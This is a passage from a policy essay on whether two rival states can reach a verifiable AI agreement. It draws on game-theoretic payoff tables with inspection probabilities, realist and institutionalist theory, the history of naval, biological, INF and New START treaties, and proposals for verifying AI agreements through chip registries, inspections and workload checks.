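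Waiting makes the plan more politically realistic, but it may also remove the uncertainty that Drexler relies on to make both sides prefer cooperation. He expects the pivot late in the race, when he allows that one side might become confident of winning. That side would have less reason to agree, and its rival would have more reason to strike first.

### The payoff table

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses a table to sum up each state's choice between cooperating, by seeking defensive stability, and seeking dominance. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

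| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The payoffs measure how well each state does by its own standards, so they don't directly measure relative security. Drexler puts a question mark in the last cell because neither side knows who would win. If each side has an even chance of gaining or losing 100, competition is worth 0 on average.

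Drexler sets cooperation at 95, close to the value of dominating the world, because he expects advanced AI to make everyone enormously richer. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, describes a scenario in which resources grow a thousandfold, and assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a state. On those assumptions, two equal states that split the gains evenly would each benefit about 92 percent as much as a state that took nine-tenths of everything. If resources only doubled, the figure would be 54 percent. His value of 95 therefore depends on extraordinary growth. It also leaves out two motives for which governments have fought wars, which Drexler calls the joys of crushing an adversary and of reclaiming sacred national soil.

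Even with such a high value for cooperation, seeking dominance is the better choice in a single round if nobody can detect cheating. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A gets 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both seek dominance and get 0, although both would get 95 by cooperating.

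Drexler instead says the obstacle is that most strategists don't believe mutual defence is technically possible, so they never consider the top-left cell. No state would accept subordination, so competition looks like the only realistic option. He may be right about how strategists think, but changing their minds would not be enough, because two governments that fully believed in defensive stability would still have a reason to cheat.

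### What inspections would change

Drexler's table doesn't include the chance that a cheater is caught. Adding one gives only an illustration, but it shows what inspections would have to achieve. Suppose A and B have an agreement and each decides whether to keep it or cheat. Inspectors catch a cheater with probability q, in time to prevent any gain, and both sides then return to competition, which is worth 0 to each. A thinks B will keep the agreement with probability p.

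If A cooperates, its expected payoff is

95p − 100(1 − p)(1 − q)

If A cheats, it is

100p(1 − q)

Cooperation is better when

p > (100/95)(1 − q)

If inspectors catch half of all cheating, A should cooperate when it thinks B is at least 53 percent likely to do so. If they catch 90 percent, that threshold falls to 11 percent. If they catch less than 5 percent, A should cheat even when it is sure that B will not. Inspections can therefore be useful even when they miss much of the cheating.

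But inspections don't rule out the outcome in which both states cheat. If A is certain that B will cheat, A should cheat too, unless inspectors catch every violation. Two states with excellent inspectors could stay in a race because each expected the other to. Something first has to raise p, the probability each state assigns to the other complying. Drexler suggests joint work on safety standards, verification methods and defensive technology, which would require little sacrifice from either side.

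Competition may be worth more or less than zero. If V is its value to one state, the condition for that state becomes

p > (1 − q)(100 + V) / (95 − V(2q − 1))

V is 0 if a state has a 50 percent chance of winning, −50 if it has a 25 percent chance, and 50 if it has a 75 percent chance. The table shows how likely the state's rival must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice for the state.

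| State's chance of winning | Value of competition, V | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50 | 62% | 26% | 4% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 53% | 11% |
| 75% | 50 | 96% | 79% | 27% |
| 90% | 80 | never | 95% | 58% |

Cooperation is much easier when the value of competing is lower. This supports the first premise, since a state that dreads the race will accept an agreement with mediocre inspections. But the last two rows are a problem for the fourth premise, because the stronger state is harder to keep in the agreement. If A's nine-to-one lead in compute gave it a 90 percent chance of winning, A would need both very good inspections and considerable trust in B, while B would settle for much less.

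The risk of losing control of AI has the opposite effect because it threatens the leader as well. Suppose A would have a three-in-four chance of winning the race if nothing went wrong, but there is a one-in-three chance of an accident as bad for A as being dominated. Competition is then worth 0 to A instead of 50. With inspectors who catch half of all cheating, the trust A needs to enter an agreement falls from 79 percent to 53 percent. Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could therefore do more to bring A into an agreement than better inspectors would.

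The timing of inspections matters as much as the odds of catching a cheater. Suppose again that the contest is even, but inspectors catch a cheater only after it has gained a head start worth 50 points and its rival has lost the same amount. With 90 percent detection, the trust A needs rises from 11 percent to 58 percent. An inspector who reliably finds a secret training run, but only after it has finished, is much less useful than the detection rate suggests.

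The value of cooperation matters most when inspections are poor. If cooperation were worth 54 instead of 95, an even contest would require 93 percent trust at a detection rate of 50 percent, and 19 percent trust at a detection rate of 90 percent. These figures cannot be used to decide what Washington or Beijing should do, because nobody can measure the payoffs and both governments would choose more than once. Repeated choices could make cooperation easier, since each side could punish the other later, unless one successful breakout ended the game.

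In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler would also use pressure to get a reluctant rival to negotiate. Drawing on a distinction made by the strategist Thomas Schelling, he prefers warnings about what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an arms race, to threats of punishment that a state may not want to carry out. In his summary of the series, he adds that building up forces can create leverage for this diplomacy. So even the leading advocate of mutual verification sees some use for a lead. But B might see a build-up as the bid for dominance it was supposed to prevent.

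He also concedes in a footnote that verification may not be strictly necessary for stability, because deterrence has kept the peace between nuclear powers. But he considers deterrence fragile and its failure potentially catastrophic. That leaves him with the claim that institutions are safer than deterrence alone, which is easier to defend than the claim that mutual security is impossible without institutions.

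### Does dropping safety rules buy security?

Even without a treaty, a government has to decide how strictly to regulate its own AI companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the idea that a state should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He calls this the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it makes sense only if a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than fast, lightly governed deployment removes.

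Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. More recent estimates support him, but a short lead still has value if something important happens during it. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development think it could.

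His evidence that rules impose little burden is more mixed. After the US Food and Drug Administration received new funding and fixed deadlines in 1992, followed by later reforms, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent with a "sandbox" in which companies test products under supervision. Both cases compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so they don't show that a regulated industry moves as fast as an unregulated one. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

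One of his examples is that China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. This undermines the common claim that American companies face an unregulated rival. But the American lead is also only about six months, so a rule that delayed every new American model by that long without slowing China could eliminate it. Winter and Bullock (2026) take a more modest position in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should adopt those and avoid overregulating in the short term.

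Abiri's security premise is the strongest part of his case. If capabilities spread within months, a government that rushes a dangerous model into use will soon face rivals with the same capabilities, and will have fewer safeguards against them. He applies this reasoning to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody controls. In each case the harm reaches the leading state too, so the argument concerns that state's own safety as well as mutual security.

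But fast diffusion also limits what one country's rules can do. American safety tests would not prevent an accident with a Chinese model. And if both countries regulated their companies perfectly, B could still fear that A's government would use its well-tested AI to dominate it. Abiri concludes that states need to coordinate and verify each other's safety measures, but also says monitoring advanced AI is extraordinarily difficult because companies develop it inside commercial clouds. His article gives good reasons for domestic safety rules but casts doubt on the third premise of the case for international ones.

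### Do institutions restrain powerful states?

The main theoretical objection, which predates the debate about AI, is that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Mearsheimer (1994) made this argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. On his view, great powers create rules that serve their interests and change or ignore them when they no longer do. He credits the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, rather than NATO, with keeping the peace in Cold War Europe, and treats NATO as one expression of that balance. Mearsheimer belongs to the realist school, which holds that states must look after themselves because no higher authority enforces agreements between them.

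Realists see two obstacles to cooperation. One is cheating, which inspections might reduce. The other is concern about relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more and the rival could turn the difference into military power. Mearsheimer thought supporters of institutions had concentrated on cheating and neglected relative gains.

His point has a large effect on the illustration with inspectors. Suppose that A subtracts ψ times B's payoff from its own, as in the formula for relative security. In an even contest, the trust it needs is then multiplied by

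(1 + ψ) / (1 − ψ)

If ψ is 0.5, the requirement triples. With 90 percent detection, A needs to think B is at least 32 percent likely to cooperate, up from 11 percent, and with 50 percent detection A should never cooperate. If ψ is 1, A cares only about relative security and sees no benefit in an agreement that helps both sides equally, so no inspection system that misses anything is good enough. Most of what the governance camp proposes would not help such a government.

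Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accept that states are self-interested and that no world government enforces their promises, and argue that this is why states want institutions. An institution can provide information, make negotiation easier, settle which of several acceptable deals to choose, and make promises more credible by letting others see who breaks them. They also argue that it can ease concerns about relative gains by showing how the benefits are divided. They ask why major states would spend so much on institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers disliked realism for ideological reasons, but Keohane and Martin did not find this convincing.

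Ruggie (1995) drew on history in another reply. After the Second World War, American officials pursued the country's interests and watched the balance of power, but they also had institutional aims and supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification. American realists opposed them at each step. This history shows that a very powerful state may choose to build institutions, but not that the institutions later restrained it. A realist could also reply that the United States was arranging the world to suit itself.

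Applied to AI, Mearsheimer's view implies that any agreement will reflect the balance of compute between the two states. With nine times B's compute, A would write the rules, exempt the systems it cared about most, and leave once the rules became inconvenient. B would expect this and put its effort into chips or sabotage. On this view, both states have reason to value their own capabilities above an inspector's report, although A's lead would not guarantee its safety, since weaker states can be expected to resist.

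Keohane and Martin's view implies that institutions will help most where A and B want the same thing but distrust each other's reports. Loss of control fits this well, since neither government wants its own AI to escape and each would benefit from learning about the other's accidents. An agreement to report accidents would change behaviour even if it did not reduce either government's ambition. A promise not to dominate is a much harder case because of the commitment problem. Defensive stability would help here if it worked, since B's chips would matter less to A once B could not easily use them to attack.

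AI may also become good at espionage, which would weaken the institutional view. One of the main reasons Keohane and Martin would expect A to stay in an agreement is that it gives A information about B that A would otherwise lack. If A's AI could find out most of the same facts by spying, A would gain less from the agreement as its lead grew, while B would come to depend on the agreement more.

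## What the history of arms control shows

If Mearsheimer is right that institutions mostly reflect power, arms control treaties should last only while they suit their strongest signatories. If Keohane and Martin are right, a treaty should also change what states do, at least where it gives each side information about the other that it couldn't easily get alone. Four treaties allow a comparison because some of the weapons they limited were easy for rivals to see and others were very hard to see.

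| Treaty | What it limited | Could rivals see it? | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Yes | Each state's own spies | It held for over a decade. Japan left at the end of 1936. |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Hardly at all | Nobody | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. |
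| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Only partly | American and Soviet inspectors | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. The US left in 2019. |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers | Launchers yes, warheads no | Satellites and inspectors | Both sides met the limits by 2018. It expired in 2026. |

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had large plans for new battleships. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, they stopped building them for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped dozens of finished and unfinished ships. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that the treaty didn't need inspectors, and had none, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new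 one. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have told whether a state was complying. Britain didn't want inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the promise would have lost its value if the French had found out how little Britain had.

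Power explains the terms of the naval treaty well. The United States could afford to outbuild everyone, and American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the negotiators knew that Japan would settle for three-fifths of American strength. But power doesn't explain why the United States accepted equality with Britain and scrapped ships it could afford to keep. It did both because the other countries would stop building too, which saved all of them money. The treaty improved mutual security for a time by slowing the arms race, although the navies spent some of the savings on cruisers.

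The Washington Naval Treaty could not restrain a state that no longer accepted the status quo. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and once free of the limits it built two battleships with guns of more than 18 inches, when the treaty had allowed 16. It hid the shipyards behind screens, and foreign navies badly underestimated the ships. Even battleships were easy to monitor only when states did not try very hard to hide them.

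### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons, but it provides no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug institutes that secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for more than a decade. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

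A realist would expect states to break the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention when it suited them, because nothing enforced it. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so it had to change little to comply. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons and built them. But the convention is a poor test of Keohane and Martin's theory that institutions help states cooperate by giving them information about each other, because it provided almost none.

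The deception probably did little damage to American relative security, since nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. It did more damage to mutual security. If an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk had released a contagious disease instead of anthrax, the disease could have spread well beyond the Soviet Union.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheaters but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

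### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty solved a similar problem. The missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night and evade satellites, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

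The second round of talks produced a narrower scheme. Inspectors would watch the gates of one missile factory on each side, and a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The scheme could miss some violations, but the negotiators thought it would catch enough. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman report that the two sides were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled the limits.

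The inspections alone do not explain the 1987 INF Treaty. The United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own missiles for their removal, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. These changes came within a few years of each other, so the case can't show which was decisive. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which a realist might take as evidence of American leverage. But the United States also had leverage before 1987, and no earlier agreement had eliminated a whole class of missile.

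The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, something American officials had suspected for some time. The United States left the treaty in 2019, complaining also that it did not limit China's missiles. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, a country may keep cheating even after inspectors catch it.

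### New START and what followed

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design, an early form of structured transparency. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it promised to respect the limits.

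New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, instead describes the United States and Russia as having no limits, no unspoken understandings and no talks on new ones, for the first time since the 1970s. If there was a handshake deal, it would have run out in August.

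Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. According to Kommersant, Washington wasn't interested because it did not want to restrict its own arsenal while China's was growing. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia wants to count British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). The analyst Ian Bremmer saw no significant practical decisions behind the gestures, according to UA.News' *US, Chinese and Russian leaders announce lower nuclear risks*.

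Power explains why the treaty ended better than it explains how the treaty worked. While it worked, the treaty let each government learn things about the other's warheads that satellites could not show. But a two-country treaty no longer suited the United States once a third country was building up its arsenal. It is too early to know whether the arsenals will grow without the limits, and the end of inspections will make any growth harder to measure.

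Scholars are similarly divided on the wider record. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020) argues that verified agreements may have kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) sees arms control partly as a tool that the superpowers used to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both could be right, because a state that signs a treaty to gain an edge can still be safer if its rival obeys it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that governments have usually pursued several at once.

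### How much inspectors may see

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why arms control treaties are rare. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they help the inspecting side attack or outbuild the other side. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, state A inspects state B, which might arm in secret. B will keep the agreement if

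d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

where λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that A detects unsuccessful work in that period, and k is what the work costs. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating. S is the value that the agreement creates, which A can offer B as a reward for complying, and d is the discount factor. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating for one period, and the left side is the reward it expects to lose.

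As an invented example, suppose that a period is a month, d is 0.99, k is 0.1, S is 1.5 and G is 10. If a month of secret work has a 5 percent chance of success, A needs a 23 percent chance of detecting it. A needs a 55 percent chance if the chance of success is 10 percent, and a 92 percent chance if it is 15 percent. Inspections good enough for a slow weapons programme could therefore be too weak for a fast one.

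The second requirement limits how much inspections can reveal. If they taught A enough about B's defences, A might do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that B will comply only if inspectors would catch at least 60 percent of cheating, but that a system able to catch more than 80 percent would reveal enough to tempt A to attack. A system that catches between 60 and 80 percent meets both requirements. If B then finds a faster way to arm and the minimum rises to 90 percent, no system can meet both.

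In the model, if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however decisive the weapon was. With perfect inspections, A would be no worse off than in an open arms race, where it would also see B arming, and both sides would save the cost of racing. This implies that AI's power doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. The result depends on inspections detecting cheating almost immediately, and on the rival still being able to respond when they do.

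Iraq shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the programmes also protected him. Since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents, he had good reason to think that giving inspectors full access might get him killed. American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

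Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. That is plausible, but a clean inspection report may not have removed the other motives for the invasion. Their evidence from the Cold War also rests largely on what officials believed about the risks of inspection, and the Soviet generals' objections show that such beliefs can serve the interests of the people who hold them. Still, the theory fits the four treaties well. The naval treaty didn't need inspectors, negotiators found safe ways to use them for the missile treaties, and no one found a safe way to use them for the germ treaty.

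### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Inspectors have a harder job when a weapon resembles ordinary goods. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so civilian uses alone can't prevent a deal. They place technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

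If military uses are easy to recognise, as with battleships, states can monitor each other from a distance. If they are hard to recognise but the technology sits in a few specialised plants, as with uranium enrichment, a state can open those plants to inspectors without exposing much else. Agreement is least likely when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspections then have to be intrusive and cover many sites. Aircraft between the wars came close to this case, as does biotechnology today.

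The parts of AI fall in different places on these scales.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How deeply is it embedded? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Poorly. The same chips can run a chatbot or plan a cyberattack. | Deeply, but many of the most advanced chips sit in large data centres. |
| AI models | Very poorly. One model can do both kinds of work. | Very deeply, and more so as companies adopt them. |
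| Military applications | It varies. An armed drone is recognisable, but its software and most cyber tools are not. | Less in the economy, but deeply in the armed forces. |

Chips look like the best target for an agreement because inspectors could count them even if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Battleships are only a partial comparison, since anyone who saw one also knew what it was for. Limiting how much computing power each side has may therefore be more practical than limiting how each side uses it. Institutions would then be controlling compute, so the compute camp and the governance camp would partly be arguing about the same thing.

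AI models are the hardest case for inspectors. To learn whether a company was training one for cyberattacks, they might have to see its training data and methods, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Few private businesses depend on military applications of AI, but inspecting a targeting system could show an enemy how to defeat it.

### Agreements between unequal states

The four treaties were mostly between states of roughly similar strength. An agreement between A and B at nine to one would be closer to the Treaty of Versailles, under which the Allies disarmed Germany in 1919. Allied inspectors had wide access, and Coe and Vaynman find that both the British and the French thought this supervision worked, though Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union. The Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s, and Germany rearmed in the 1930s. The arrangement left Germany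 with a grievance and gave the Allies relative security for as long as they were willing to enforce it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted much longer, although it is unequal too. Its five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to work towards disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Other members promise not to build the weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has succeeded in building nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes.

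States choose which treaties to join, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's impressive record may partly reflect which states joined. Switzerland or Mexico might never have built a bomb anyway, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built one. Members could therefore be less likely than non-members to build a bomb even if the treaty had no effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood, on the assumption that such countries would have similar attitudes to nuclear weapons. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s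 Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

Matching can only adjust for what researchers measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. When two countries look equally likely to join the treaty and only one does, the other may have stayed out because it wanted a bomb. But for the treaty to have had no effect, this hidden difference would have to be large. If only countries with a secret interest in the weapons ever pursued them, that interest would have to be almost six times as common among non-members as among the members they resembled. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also suggest that only a large unmeasured factor could reverse their result.

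Other evidence is less consistent. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There are so few nuclear programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Their study makes it unlikely that the treaty had no effect, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

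The treaty may also change behaviour after a country joins. A later government may want nuclear weapons, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to states that might respond with sanctions or force. This deterrent requires both an institution whose inspectors provide warning and states powerful enough to pose a threat. In 1975 South Korea ratified the treaty under American pressure while it was considering building a bomb. A comparison of members and non-members would attribute South Korea's restraint to the treaty, though American power was at least partly responsible.

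### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The nuclear treaties depended on a balance that may not exist for AI. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, so a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed little. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating matters less. If a small secret lead in AI could grow quickly into a large one, inspectors would have much less room for error. But if Fearon is right that AI won't let one state disarm another, nuclear weapons would limit the gains from cheating on an AI agreement, and imperfect inspections might be enough.

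Nuclear material is slow to make and comes from large, specialised plants. Chip production is similarly concentrated, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could confirm that a missile was gone by watching workers destroy it, whereas watching a company delete a model would not show whether another copy existed.

Numerical limits on AI would also become outdated faster than limits on warheads, because a warhead remains about as destructive ten years after a treaty is signed. If training costs keep falling as fast as CNAS estimated, a limit on spending would be far too loose after five years, the length of New START's extension. A limit on total computing power would loosen more slowly, since better chips would not raise the amount allowed. The parties would have to keep renegotiating either limit, and each negotiation would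 give the side that was ahead a chance to leave.

Giving up missiles also cost the economy nothing, whereas a strict limit on AI could cost companies and the public a great deal. AI's economic value makes a ban less likely, but it gives negotiators something to trade. The NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that accepted inspections, and A could offer B access to advanced chips on similar terms. The offer would be worth less if B could rent the chips elsewhere or distil A's models.

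For the danger of losing control, biology may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because an escaped pathogen or AI agent, unlike a missile, could copy itself and spread into countries that had no part in the accident. Biology is also the field in which a treaty without inspectors failed most completely. But AI requires large numbers of chips that only a few companies can produce, while making a dangerous pathogen doesn't depend on any similarly scarce physical input.

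## Can an agreement on AI be verified?

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because they are the part of AI most like what arms inspectors have counted before. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons now usually cited. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are also easy to count and easier to withhold than data or methods, and only a few firms can make them.

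The compute camp needs these properties so that a leading state can deny chips to its rivals, and the governance camp needs them so that inspectors can find out who has chips. If people could train the strongest AI on home computers, the leading state would have no lead to protect, and inspectors could not verify an agreement by counting chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared data centres did the work it reported, that this work obeyed the rules, that these data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no hidden ones. A cheating state will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports but only 40 percent of hidden data centres, the system's overall detection rate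 is about 40 percent.

Inspectors also have to avoid learning too much, because of the trade-off between transparency and security that limited earlier treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) studies this problem for five families of possible agreement. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows each side the other's compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed, says the report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust.

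The main methods differ in how close they come to that ideal.

| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | Whom the two sides must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and location checks | Who holds the chips and roughly where | Where data centres are and how big they are | Chipmakers and sellers | Registries could start now. Secure location checks need better chips. |
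| Data-centre inspection | That the listed chips are present, or switched off | The layout of the site | Inspectors, who might spy | Usable now, but slow and costly |
| Workload checks | Whether the chips did the work their owner reported | Possibly models, data and code | Whoever builds the sensors and analyses the results | Partly developed |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | That chips kept to agreed rules with no inspector present | Very little, if they work as intended | The designers and makers of the devices | Mostly unbuilt |
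| Intelligence and whistleblowers | That someone cheated, but not that nobody did | Whatever the source knows | The people reporting, and the state that relays their claims | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

### Finding the chips

A chip registry lists the location, type and serial number of every chip above some minimum quantity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their draft agreement would require each state to submit a register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

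New chips would be easier to register than chips already in use. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could track chips from those plants to a data centre and eventually to their destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples instead of every chip. For chips already in use, governments would have to search sales records, interview people who build data centres and investigate suspected smuggling. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

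A location check could confirm part of the register remotely. A chip would answer a coded signal, and the delay would show the maximum distance to the chip. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The check might expose a chip that had gone to the wrong continent, but it would not show what the chip was computing. It also depends on security features that current chips largely lack.

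Inspectors could visit the registered sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", and it has the strongest precedent of any method. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with possible AI equivalents.

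Inspection visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a finding that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest evidence of how chips are used comes from cloud companies, which can estimate from their own records how much work each customer has done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula:

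operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. Cloud companies would send the totals to the US Commerce Department or to auditors twice a year. They would need to pool their data because a customer can split its work among several of them. This could help enforce export rules, but a report every six months would often arrive after a training run had finished. The scheme also assumes that the cloud company is honest, but in an agreement between rivals, the company might be helping its government cheat.

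Baker and colleagues therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chips' owner. Sensors could measure how much power the chips draw, and inspectors could compare this with what the reported work should need. Inspectors could also rerun random segments of a reported training run on computers they trust and check whether the results roughly match. Smaller projects could still go unnoticed within the sensors' margin of error, and a state might be able to fabricate records of training that never happened, which inspectors would need further tests to catch.

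Scher and colleagues suggest a simpler option, which is to link chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow cables would let a company keep serving its existing models but make large-scale training impractical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world that would record evidence of everything that went in or out. Inspectors could later check the owner's reports against that evidence. The proposal doesn't address hidden data centres.

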